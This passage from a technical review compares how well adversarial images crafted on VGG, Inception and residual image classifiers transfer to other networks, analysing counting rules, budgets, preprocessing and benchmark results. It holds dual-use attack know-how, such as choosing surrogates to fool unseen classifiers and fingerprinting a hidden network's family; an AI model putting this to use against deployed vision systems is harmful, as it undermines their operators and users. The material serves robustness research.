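| Of these, images that fool the target anyway | 60 | 0 |
| Narrow count | 300/600 = 50% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Full count | 360/1,000 = 36% | 400/1,000 = 40% |

The narrow count suits an attacker who tries each image on the surrogate first and submits only those that fool it. Half of A's submissions would then fool the target, compared with 40% of B's. But this attacker can submit only 300 images from A and 400 from B, which matters if the aim is to make the target misclassify as many of the 1,000 images as possible.

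The narrow count also compares the surrogates on different images, and A's 600 may be the easy ones. Suppose 330 of B's 400 successes fall among those 600 images and 70 among the other 400 images. B then has a higher success rate than A in both groups, 55% to 50% and 17.5% to 15%, but still has the lower narrow count.

Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the full count. Zhao and colleagues call the success rate on the surrogate "not relevant to transferability", but it is still useful to report, because published full rates cannot be converted into narrow ones without knowing how many images fooled both models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM fooled the surrogate ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Between 3.8% and 49.2% of all images could have fooled both, so the narrow count could be anywhere between 8% and 100%. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of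 images and VGG-16 on 36.5%, so its narrow count must be between 36.2% and 36.7%. The choice of count matters most for one-step attacks and small budets, where many images fail to fool the surrogate.

### Images the target already misclassifies

The full count includes images that the target already misclassifies, so an attack that changes nothing still scores the target's error rate on ordinary photographs. Based on the accuracies that Su and colleagues list, this would be about 28.5% for VGG-16 and 19.6% for Inception-ResNet-v2.

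Counting the target's existing errors as successful attacks raises all surrogates' scores about equally when they attack the same target, but it can distort the ranking when two networks attack each other. If VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 each fool the other on 20% of the images the other had classified correctly, and the images already misclassified stay that way, Inception-ResNet-v2 scores 42.8% as a surrogate against VGG-16, while VGG-16 scores 35.7% against Inception-ResNet-v2. The 7-point difference comes entirely from VGG-16's lower accuracy.

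The usual remedy is to keep only images that the networks classify correctly before the attack. Zhao and colleagues select 5,000 images that all four of their convolutional networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19) classify correctly. They did not apply this filter to their fifth target, the vision transformer ViT-B, which misclassified 5.3% of the unaltered images. A basic iterated attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 21.2% of the images, so up to a quarter of those errors may not be due to the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) applies a stricter filter, using 500 images per test that every surrogate and target classifies correctly.

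One drawback of filtering is that adding a network can change the image set. Another is that images every network classifies correctly are probably easier than average. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also filters the images in its benchmark, TA-Bench, but reports the target's accuracy on the adversarial images instead of a success rate, which makes it easier to add targets later.

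### Budget, targets and number of steps

TA-Bench uses ten networks as both surrogates and targets, and each surrogate attacks the other nine. Another 15 networks serve only as targets. The standard budget is 8 levels, half the usual 16, but Li and colleagues repeated the main tests at 16. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets in percent, so lower figures mean better transfer. FIA disrupts important features in a middle layer of the surrogate. The combined attack adds noise, random resizing, shifts and other variations to a momentum method.

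| Attack | Budget | Targets | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 8 | nine others | 87.79 | 91.21 | 93.71 | 90.28 |
| I-FGSM | 16 | nine others | 76.99 | 80.93 | 88.83 | 82.21 |
| I-FGSM | 8 | 15 new | 89.95 | 91.13 | 95.21 | 93.20 |
| FIA | 8 | nine others | 68.48 | 71.86 | 83.84 | 76.06 |
| FIA | 8 | 15 new | 74.01 | 72.69 | 87.48 | 81.52 |
| Combined | 8 | nine others | 35.70 | 48.33 | 58.62 | 32.74 |
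| Combined | 8 | 15 new | 52.38 | 57.09 | 69.70 | 42.13 |

Inception-v3 is the weakest of these four surrogates in every row, but the order of the other three changes. With I-FGSM and the nine original targets, ViT-B leads VGG-19 by about one point at a budget of 8 and trails it by about one point at 16, so this reversal is weak evidence. With FIA, VGG-19 trails ResNet-50 by 3.4 points on the original targets and leads by 1.3 on the new ones. The same reversal occurs with ILA, another middle-layer attack.

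A surrogate is never used to attack itself, so no two surrogates in the nine-target rows are tested on exactly the same set of targets. Li and colleagues published one comparison target by target, for the combined attack with an added technique that favours gradients through skip connections. The average target accuracy was 31.97% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 28.80% with ViT-B. On the eight targets they share, the averages are 29.9% and 28.6%, which reduces ViT-B's lead by more than half.

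The average over all eight targets hides how much the better surrogate depended on the type of target. On the four convolutional targets, which include VGG-19 and Inception-v3, the average accuracy was 17.1% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 33.9% with ViT-B. On the other four, three transformers and a network built from fully connected layers, it was 42.7% with ResNet-50 and 23.4% with ViT-B. ResNet-50 was the far better choice against VGG-19 and Inception-v3. Li and colleagues recommend vision transformers as surrogates in general, but these figures support that advice only for an attacker who expects a varied set of targets.

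The number of steps also affects the results. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks reached their best transfer within ten steps and could then decline, whereas attacks that vary the input image had not converged by then. Stopping every attack at ten steps therefore favours momentum methods. The curves had similar shapes on all four surrogates tested, so the number of steps more clearly distorts comparisons of attacks than comparisons of surrogates. They recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps, which would reveal a surrogate whose transfer peaks unusually early or late.

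### Resizing, rounding and weights

Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, and TA-Bench reproduces each target's own procedure. For ResNet-50, this means resizing the adversarial image to 256×256 pixels and keeping the central 224×224, which discards about 23% of the area along with the perturbation there. When Li and colleagues applied the full procedures to I-FGSM images from a ResNet-50 surrogate, average target accuracy rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Preprocessing therefore undid about one in eight of the attack's successes.

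Differences in input size complicate comparisons of VGG and Inception. An adversarial image computed on Inception-v3 at 299 pixels must be shrunk before it is given to a 224-pixel target, while one computed on VGG can be used unchanged. Wang and colleagues avoid this by shrinking all images to 224 pixels at the start. Zhao and colleagues prepare images at 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 for the other networks, and treat any later processing of the adversarial image as a defence.

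Rounding pixel values when saving the image usually matters less. Zhao and colleagues say one reason to use the sign of the gradient is that it keeps pixel values whole, but this works only if the step is also a whole number of levels. TA-Bench's pixel-limited attacks meet this condition because they use steps of one level. Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6 levels, so a pixel that moves up nine times and down once ends 12.8 levels higher, which an ordinary image file stores as 13. Rounding changes a pixel by at most half a level, or about 3% of a 16-level budget. It is a greater risk for attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, which keep the change very small.

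An architecture's name also doesn't specify its weights. The VGG-19 in TA-Bench has batch normalisation, which the original lacks. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently, and Li and colleagues found that they transfer differently. When they used an attack designed for transformers together with the combined attack, average target accuracy was 35.93% for images from ViT-B, 24.70% for BEiT-B and 18.61% for DeiT-B. This 17-point difference is larger than many differences between architectures, so a result for one set of VGG or Inception weights may not hold for another.

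### What standardised comparisons changed

The 2022 version of Zhao and colleagues' study covered 23 attacks and nine defences. A later version covers eleven defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service. The journal version is Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They sorted the attacks into five groups by method and compared those in each group under the same settings, because they judged only about half of earlier comparisons to be fair.

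DI (2019) randomly resizes and pads the input image, normally using one altered copy per step. VT, a later method, averages gradients from 20 noisy copies. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, DI with one copy had a transfer rate of 65.38%, and VT with 20 copies had a rate of 68.62%. When DI also used 20 copies, its rate rose to 76.46%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the greater variety of its altered images, which they measured by how much the alterations change the network's top score. Of the five methods, DI had the highest value and Admix, which blends in parts of other images, had the lowest. DI and Admix also rank first and last in transfer, but the order of the methods between them matches less well. SI, which rescales pixel values, had a higher value than VT, yet VT transferred better from ResNet-50 to all four undefended targets.

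In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues gave a simple attack the same noise and the same 20 gradient computations per step as VT, and the simple attack transferred better. IR and TAIG also transferred less well than matched baselines. Much of these methods' gain therefore seems to come from averaging over more gradients. The same may be true of Niu and colleagues' GGS, which computes 20 extra gradients per step.

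An improvement can also disappear when the rest of the attack gets stronger. When Li and colleagues added NAA, another middle-layer attack, to I-FGSM, target accuracy averaged over all ten surrogates fell from 91.58% to 72.65%. Adding it to the combined attack made that attack slightly weaker, with accuracy rising from 42.42% to 42.60%. They had tuned each method separately for each surrogate on 500 images outside the test set, so poor settings are a less likely explanation, although a real attacker could not tune against the targets as they did.

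Attacks with the same pixel budget can differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues measured the image changes in five other ways and found almost all transfer attacks more noticeable than the basic iterated attack. This is relevant to Dong and colleagues' suggestion that momentum helps partly by moving the image further within the same limit. Surrogates could also differ in how far they move the image, so a higher transfer rate may partly reflect a larger overall change.

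### What a comparison of surrogates must hold fixed

- The original images, limited to those that every surrogate and target classifies correctly.
- The targets, with none of the competing surrogates among them and separate results for each family.
- The attack, budget, step size and number of gradient computations, with equal effort spent on tuning.
- The image size, preprocessing and rounding between surrogate and target.
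- The exact weights of every network.
- The counting rule, with each surrogate's own success rate reported beside the transfer rate.

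## Direct comparisons of VGG and Inception surrogates

Few studies compute attacks on both VGG and Inception networks and test them on the same targets. Researchers tend to use one standard set of networks or the other. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025), for example, uses three Inception networks and a residual network on the images from the 2017 competition. Its only VGG network appears in a separate test on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

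Most direct comparisons favour VGG over Inception. They disagree about whether VGG also transfers better than residual networks.

### Eighteen networks in 306 pairs

Su and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 18 networks that include VGG networks and five from the Inception family (Inception-v1 to v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2). Each network served as the surrogate against the other 17, giving 306 ordered pairs. They drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and excluded, for each surrogate, the images it misclassified. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and EAD-L1, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For untargeted attacks they used the full set of images. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the chosen label was among the target network's five most probable labels, which is easier than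 making it the most probable.

Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred better than those made on the other networks, in both targeted and untargeted attacks and with every attack method. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG's plain convolutions, which the other networks build on, might explain this. With I-FGSM, transfer between residual networks of different depths was close to 100%, but transfer to other designs could be far lower. An attacker could use this to identify a hidden network's family, by submitting examples made on networks from several families and comparing their success rates.

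Transfer was sometimes one-sided. I-FGSM examples from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while those from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. This could mean that VGG-16 is a good surrogate, or that it is a hard target. A rough model separates the two. Let the transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ be

$$r(s,t) = a_s + b_t$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the surrogate and $b_t$ the weakness of the target. For two networks A and B that attack each other, and a third network C that both attack,

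$$r(A,B) - r(B,A) = (a_A - a_B) + (b_B - b_A), \qquad r(A,C) - r(B,C) = a_A - a_B$$

Only the comparison on target C isolates the effect of the surrogate. Real transfer rates are not exactly additive, and adversarial examples transfer especially well between networks of the same family, so C should belong to neither family. In the grids, the VGG stripes extend across targets from all families, which indicates that VGG was the stronger surrogate in those experiments.

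The counting rule does not explain VGG's lead over Inception-v2. Suppose VGG-16 (71.5% accurate) and Inception-v2 (73.9%) both classify the same 65% of images correctly. Before any attack, Inception-v2 then misclassifies 9% of the images VGG-16 gets right, and VGG-16 misclassifies 12% of the images Inception-v2 gets right. These existing errors favour Inception-v2 as a surrogate by about three percentage points.

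The difference in image sizes is a greater concern. Su and colleagues found that resizing weakened the attacks, so they cropped images that were too large for the target and added a white border to those that were too small. When an image made for VGG-16 is enlarged this way for Inception-v3, the border covers 44% of the result. The border itself may cause errors, which would be included in the full count as transfer. VGG-16 and Inception-v2 both take 224-pixel images, so this pair avoids the problem.

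The perturbation budgets were also large. The I-FGSM grids use values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The formulas scale pixels from 0 to 1, so these correspond to about 26, 51 and 77 pixel levels. VGG transferred well at all three, but even the smallest is well above the usual budget of 16.

### Strong attacks, clipped afterwards

Petrov and Hospedales used seven surrogates: two VGG networks, three Inception-family networks, and one ensemble for each family. Their 496 images came from only five classes, and all five single networks classified each image correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. The researchers chose these unusually easy images so that random changes would rarely cause errors.

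They worried that a budget suited to one attack could be unfair to another, because the attacks change images by very different amounts. So they first ran each attack at a strength that fooled its surrogate on at least 98% of the images. FGSM moved pixels by 100 levels, I-FGSM took 100 steps of one level, and Carlini-Wagner ran for 100 iterations with a confidence parameter of 50. They then clipped the changes to budgets from 0 to 150 levels in steps of five.

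| Attack | Surrogates, best first |
|---|---|
| FGSM | VGG ensemble; VGG-19 and VGG-16; Inception ensemble; Inception-ResNet-v2; Inception-v3; Xception |
| I-FGSM, small budgets | VGG ensemble; VGG-19; VGG-16; Inception family |
| Carlini-Wagner | VGG-19 and VGG-16; Inception-ResNet-v2; Xception; Inception-v3; the two ensembles |

Every VGG network ranked above every Inception network with all three attacks. The order stayed the same when the structural similarity index, a measure of image quality that follows human perception more closely, replaced the pixel limit. VGG's lead is therefore unlikely to come from more visible changes to the images.

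Clipping afterwards affects each attack differently. It is harmless with FGSM because the direction for each pixel comes from a single gradient at the original image, so clipping a step of 100 levels to 10 gives the same image as FGSM with a budget of 10.

With I-FGSM, most of the gradients in the long version come from images far outside the smaller budget. For example, early gradients might push a pixel up by 10 levels, and later ones might push it down to 30 levels below its original value. Clipping the change to 10 levels would then leave the pixel 10 levels down. An attack limited to 10 levels from the start would never have reached the images that produced the later gradients, and might have left the pixel 10 levels up.

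With Carlini-Wagner, clipping also alters the relative sizes of the pixel changes. If the limit is 10 levels, changes of 30 in one pixel and 3 in another become 10 and 3, so the ratio falls from ten to about three. The attack optimizes these changes together to reach a certain confidence on the surrogate, and the clipped image may no longer reach it.

The I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner rankings therefore apply to long attacks that the researchers cut down afterwards. A surrogate might rank differently in an attack designed for the smaller budget. The FGSM ranking does not have this weakness, and it also puts both VGG networks ahead of all three Inception networks.

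Petrov and Hospedales also report average success rates for the strongest surrogate in each attack:

| Clipping limit (levels) | FGSM (%) | I-FGSM (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 | 63 | 70 | 62 |
| 30 | 71 | 81 | 71 |
| 50 | 83 | 88 | 81 |
| 70 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

These averages include the surrogate itself, so they overstate transfer. The Carlini-Wagner figures are for VGG-19. If the 48% at a limit of 10 is an average over the five single networks, and VGG-19 misclassified all of its own images, the other four averaged 35%. If VGG-16 also misclassified every image, the three Inception networks averaged only 13%. Including the surrogate also favours attacks that are especially effective on it. This may partly explain why I-FGSM outperforms FGSM at 20 and 30 levels here, although it usually transferred less well in Dong and colleagues' tests.

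### VGG against residual networks

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, compared VGG with residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. On ImageNet they added DenseNet-121. They included no Inception network. Their main attack was 40 steps of PGD, a form of I-FGSM that starts from a random point within the budget, which was 8 levels. They used the narrow count, on images that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly.

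On both CIFAR datasets, adversarial examples made on VGG transferred better to residual networks than examples made on residual networks did to VGG. Ravikumar and colleagues also found that residual networks were easier to fool, so part of the difference comes from the targets. They cite an earlier argument by Wu and colleagues that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because it can be stronger in one direction than the other.

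On ImageNet, the trends held only "to certain extent", and transfer generally fell sharply, especially with Carlini-Wagner. The researchers still recommend VGG as a surrogate because of its high average across targets. But they also note that transfer within the VGG family raised VGG's average as a target. The same results count towards its average as a surrogate, so the ImageNet averages are weaker evidence for VGG than the CIFAR results.

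Their tests of repeated training show how much results can vary with the same architecture. They trained ten copies of each network from different random starting weights and measured transfer between the copies. They did this with both stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter set to 30. The distance is the Euclidean size of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation.

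| Network | Training | PGD transfer (%) | Carlini-Wagner transfer (%) | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 89.9 | 82.9 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 98.2 | 25.1 | 0.27 |
| VGG-11 | SGD | 58.6 | 95.1 | 1.19 |
| VGG-11 | Adam | 51.8 | 5.9 | 0.37 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | SGD | 83.0 | 86.8 | 1.04 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | Adam | 49.1 | 8.5 | 0.46 |

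With SGD, the transfer rates in the table usually varied by only one or two percentage points between copies, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain the larger differences between architectures. The training algorithm had a much larger effect. For VGG-11, Carlini-Wagner transfer fell from 95.1% with SGD to 5.9% with Adam.

Much of this drop probably comes from the size of the perturbations, which were more than three times as large with SGD. Su and colleagues point out that networks differ in the range of their logits, so the lead required by a given confidence parameter is easier to reach on some networks than on others. If one network's logits are three times as large as another's but their labels agree, a lead of 30 on the first corresponds to a lead of 10 on the second. Comparing surrogates at a fixed confidence therefore gives them unequal perturbation budgets, unless the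 researchers clip the perturbations as Petrov and Hospedales did.

The narrow count also makes the plain VGG-11 look better. PGD fooled the surrogate on 7,039 of about 8,480 usable images, and 4,123 of those 7,039 also fooled another copy of VGG-11. The transfer rate is therefore 59% by the narrow count but 49% of all usable images. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, PGD fooled the surrogate on nearly every usable image, so the rate is about 90% by either count. If VGG-11's rate fell similarly when its copies attacked residual networks, VGG's advantage on CIFAR would be smaller by the full count.

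### One perturbation for all images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, tested a different kind of transfer. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds unchanged to any image. To compute one, they went through 10,000 training images and added the current pattern $v$ to each. If the surrogate's label did not change, they found the smallest further change $\Delta v$ that would move the image across the decision boundary, and updated the pattern:

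$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon(v + \Delta v)$$

They repeated the process until the pattern fooled the surrogate often enough on the training images. The budget was 10 levels. They then tested the pattern on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the fooling ratio, the share of images whose label changed:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_n+v) \neq f(x_n)]$$

This ratio compares the target's new label with its old one, not with the correct label. An image the target already misclassified counts only if the pattern changes the predicted label, so a less accurate target does not automatically raise the score.

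The table gives the fooling ratios in percent for four of the six surrogates. CaffeNet and VGG-F are older, shallower networks. VGG-F comes from the Oxford group but predates the VGG design, which uses small filters throughout.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
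| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 |

VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are well matched here because their patterns fooled their own surrogates on 78.3% and 78.9% of images. On the three targets outside both families (VGG-F, CaffeNet and ResNet-152), the VGG-16 pattern fooled an average of 60.9% of images and the GoogLeNet pattern 45.2%. The ResNet-152 pattern also fooled fewer images than the VGG-16 pattern on every target they shared.

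One weakness is that each row is based on a single pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five numerically dissimilar patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images, but they do not report how much transfer rates vary between such patterns.

### The 2025 universal comparison

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports new results for many of the same networks. It includes the original method and SPGD, which came later and computes a universal perturbation by gradient steps. The table compares these results with those from 2016. The VGG network is VGG-16 in the first two columns of results and VGG-19 in the last.

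| Surrogate → target | Original method, 2016 (%) | Original method, 2025 (%) | SPGD, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG → GoogLeNet | 56.5 | 36.2 | 47.8 |
| GoogLeNet → VGG | 39.2 | 49.8 | 65.9 |
| VGG → ResNet-152 | 63.4 | 31.3 | 45.4 |
| GoogLeNet → ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 29.7 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-152 → GoogLeNet | 50.5 | 36.0 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-152 → VGG | 47.0 | 49.2 | 74.2 |

In the 2025 results, GoogLeNet fooled VGG more often than VGG fooled GoogLeNet, the opposite of the 2016 result. This was mainly because VGG was easier to fool. With SPGD, the pattern from VGG-19 fooled ResNet-152 only slightly more often than the pattern from GoogLeNet did, by 0.8 percentage points. The pattern from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 much more often than it fooled GoogLeNet, by 19.2 points. From these two differences, the additive model predicts a gap of 18.4 points in GoogLeNet's favour, and the actual gap was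 18.1. In 2016, by contrast, VGG-16's advantage over GoogLeNet as a surrogate against ResNet-152 was 17.9 points.

VGG's advantage as a surrogate therefore almost disappeared on ResNet-152. On AlexNet, the only other target outside both families, GoogLeNet did better than VGG in 2025, by 6 points with the original method and 10 with SPGD. The ranking also depended on the number of images used to compute the pattern. When SPGD had only 500 images, VGG-19 was about two points ahead of GoogLeNet on both AlexNet and ResNet-152.

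The original method gave different rankings in 2016 and 2025, so the choice of attack cannot be the only cause of the difference. Different weights, preprocessing or settings may be responsible. VGG-16 remains a possible universal surrogate in both sets of results, but its large lead in 2016 does not appear to be a fixed property of the architecture.

*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) gives further evidence that VGG networks can be easy targets. Its attack computes a universal pattern from a network's output labels alone. The pattern computed on GoogLeNet changed the labels of 62.9% of images on VGG-16 and 57.3% on VGG-19, but only 34.6% on GoogLeNet itself.

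### Differences within the Inception family

The Inception surrogate in these comparisons may be GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 or Inception-ResNet-v2, and the choice affects the results. The best-known comparison within the Inception family is in the momentum paper by Dong and colleagues. The figures are success rates for untargeted MI-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, on 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly. The last column averages the three adversarially trained Inception targets.

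| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | – | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 12.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 65.6 | – | 54.9 | 46.3 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 69.8 | 62.1 | – | 50.6 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 | – | 18.9 |

Inception-v3 was the weakest of the three Inception surrogates. It trailed Inception-ResNet-v2 by 15 points on ResNet-152, a target outside the Inception family. As a surrogate, ResNet-152 matched Inception-v3 on Inception-v4 and came within about three points of it on Inception-ResNet-v2, even though both targets are in Inception-v3's family. Adversarial examples from ResNet-152 also transferred better to the adversarially trained Inception networks than those from Inception-v3 or Inception-v4.

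The differences between the three Inception surrogates depend on the attack. With one-step FGSM, they fooled ResNet-152 on 25.3% to 27.2% of images, which alone would give little reason to prefer any of them. The range was 16.2% to 22.8% with I-FGSM and 35.6% to 50.6% with momentum.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) repeated the comparison with ResNet-101 as the residual network. MI-FGSM examples from Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled it at rates of 44.0%, 54.1% and 60.0%, so the surrogates ranked in the same order, with a similar spread. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports a rate of 57.6% from Inception-ResNet-v2 to ResNet-152, seven points higher than Dong and colleagues found. In its results, surrogates also did better against targets from their own family. Examples from ResNet-152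 fooled ResNet-101 on 85.2% of images, compared with 57.9% for Inception-ResNet-v2. Against Inception-v3, the rates were 55.9% for ResNet-152 and 76.1% for Inception-ResNet-v2.

None of these three studies includes VGG, but their results suggest that comparing VGG with Inception-v3 overstates the gap between VGG and the best Inception surrogate. Petrov and Hospedales included Inception-ResNet-v2, which was the best single Inception network with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. Both VGG networks still transferred better.

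### Targeted transfer

VGG's position changes most in targeted attacks. Researchers long considered these attacks very hard to transfer, and the leading methods trained a separate model for each target label. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argued that simple attacks could transfer surprisingly well without such models or extra data. Earlier researchers missed this mainly because they stopped the attacks after too few iterations.

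The attack they proposed minimises the logit loss, which is simply the negative logit of the chosen label $t$:

$$J_{\text{logit}}(x',t) = -Z(x')_t$$

The usual cross-entropy loss levels off once the surrogate gives the chosen label nearly all the probability. The logit loss does not level off this way, as *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) also notes, so later steps can keep raising that label's logit.

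*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reran this attack with Zhao, Liu and Larson's published code, using each of four networks as both surrogate and target. The budget was 16 levels, and the attack also used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing to allow for small shifts. The table gives the percentage of images that the target assigned to the chosen label after 300 steps, averaged over five runs. The VGG-16 has batch normalisation.

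| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 71.8 | 62.4 | 10.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.5 | – | 37.8 | 7.5 |
| VGG-16 | 11.6 | 13.9 | – | 1.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | – |

Adversarial examples made with VGG-16 transferred to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 about five times as well as those made with Inception-v3. When the two models attacked each other, however, Inception-v3's examples had a 2.8% success rate against VGG-16, compared with 1.3% for VGG-16's examples against Inception-v3. This again reflects the targets, because Inception-v3 was much harder to fool. ResNet-50's examples fooled it on only 10.9% of images, compared with 62.4% for VGG-16.

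VGG and Inception were both much weaker surrogates than ResNet-50. Against DenseNet-121, attacks from ResNet-50 succeeded 71.8% of the time and those from VGG-16 only 13.9%. Running the attack for too few steps does not explain VGG-16's low rate. After 20 steps, the rates were 31.4% and 3.5%. Further steps reduced the ratio between them from about nine to about five but widened the gap from 28 to 58 percentage points.

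*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also reports that VGG-16 and Inception-v3 were generally weaker surrogates than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 for a range of targeted attacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as its ordinary surrogates and VGG-16 and Inception-v3 only as targets in the same test. Inception-v3 remained the hardest target. A basic attack from ResNet-50 reached 3.9% on Inception-v3 and 30.5% on VGG-16, and further adjusting the adversarial images raised these rates to 13.6% and 60.2%.

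These results conflict with those of Su and colleagues, who found VGG the best surrogate for targeted attacks too. Their success criterion was more lenient, and their largest budget was nearly five times as high. They also used different residual networks and attacks without momentum or random resizing. These two techniques may help a residual surrogate more than a VGG one. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, ResNet-50's lead over VGG-19 grew from 3.4 points with I-FGSM to 12.6 with the combined attack.

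The studies also differ in whether their VGG networks used batch normalisation. The VGG networks that trailed ResNet-50 in the logit-loss test and in Li and colleagues' benchmark had it, while the original VGG networks, which transferred best in the tests of Su and colleagues and of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, did not. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that batch normalisation is the cause of the different results. To find out, researchers would have to test both versions of VGG with the same attack and the same targets.

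### Rankings by study

The table ranks the surrogates in each comparison from best to worst, using targets outside their own families where possible. "BN" marks a VGG network with batch normalisation.

| Study | Attack | Budget (levels) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Universal | 10 | VGG-16 and VGG-19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet |
| *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* | Universal, SPGD | Same for all surrogates | On ResNet-152: VGG-19 and GoogLeNet level; on AlexNet: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 |
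| Su and colleagues | I-FGSM, untargeted | 26 to 77 | VGG-16 and VGG-19 ahead of all Inception and residual networks |
| Petrov and Hospedales | FGSM | 5 to 150, clipped afterwards | VGG-19 and VGG-16, Inception-ResNet-v2, Inception-v3, Xception |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | PGD, untargeted | 8 | VGG ahead of residual networks on CIFAR, less clearly on ImageNet |
| Li and colleagues | I-FGSM, untargeted | 8 and 16 | ResNet-50, VGG-19 (BN), Inception-v3 |
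| Dong and colleagues | MI-FGSM, untargeted | 16 | Inception-ResNet-v2, Inception-v4, Inception-v3 |
| *Logit Margin Matters* | Logit loss, targeted | 16 | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 (BN), Inception-v3 |

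## Architectural explanations for VGG's transfer

Adversarial examples made on VGG usually transfer better than those made on Inception, but studies have ranked VGG both above and below residual networks as a surrogate. A good architectural explanation has to account for both findings. It also has to distinguish VGG's effectiveness as a surrogate from its vulnerability as a target, which several comparisons found to be high.

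### Plain convolutions as a common stem

Su and colleagues briefly suggest that VGG's simple convolutions, "the stem of all other networks", might explain why attacks computed on it transfer. VGG contains little besides stacked convolutions, while later networks add branches, skip connections or other special parts. By this argument, an attack computed on VGG can exploit only what plain convolutions respond to, so it should work on every network that contains them. An attack computed on a newer network may depend on that network's special parts and fail elsewhere. Su and colleagues did not test this argument.

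If "stem" means a historical ancestor, VGG should have no special advantage against GoogLeNet, which competed against it in 2014 and did not descend from it. Yet in the 2016 tests of universal perturbations by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the VGG-16 pattern fooled GoogLeNet more often than the ResNet-152 pattern did. It also did better against CaffeNet, which is older than VGG. In the 2025 universal comparison, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet were almost level as surrogates against ResNet-152, although on this reading VGG-19 should have done better because ResNet-152 is a later network.

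AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, was an earlier plain stack of convolutions. Su and colleagues describe VGG as similar to AlexNet but much deeper. Among their 18 networks, both VGG networks transferred better than AlexNet, so being early and simple is not enough to explain VGG's transfer.

"Stem" could instead refer to structure. VGG uses only 3×3 filters, and many later networks use mostly 3×3 filters, while AlexNet's first two layers use 11×11 and 5×5 filters. This reading fits AlexNet's weaker transfer. If it is right, VGG should also transfer less well to GoogLeNet, whose blocks mix several filter sizes, than to networks built mainly from 3×3 filters. The VGG-16 pattern did fool ResNet-152 more often than it fooled GoogLeNet, but it fooled VGG-F, which predates the small-filter design, as often as it fooled ResNet-152.

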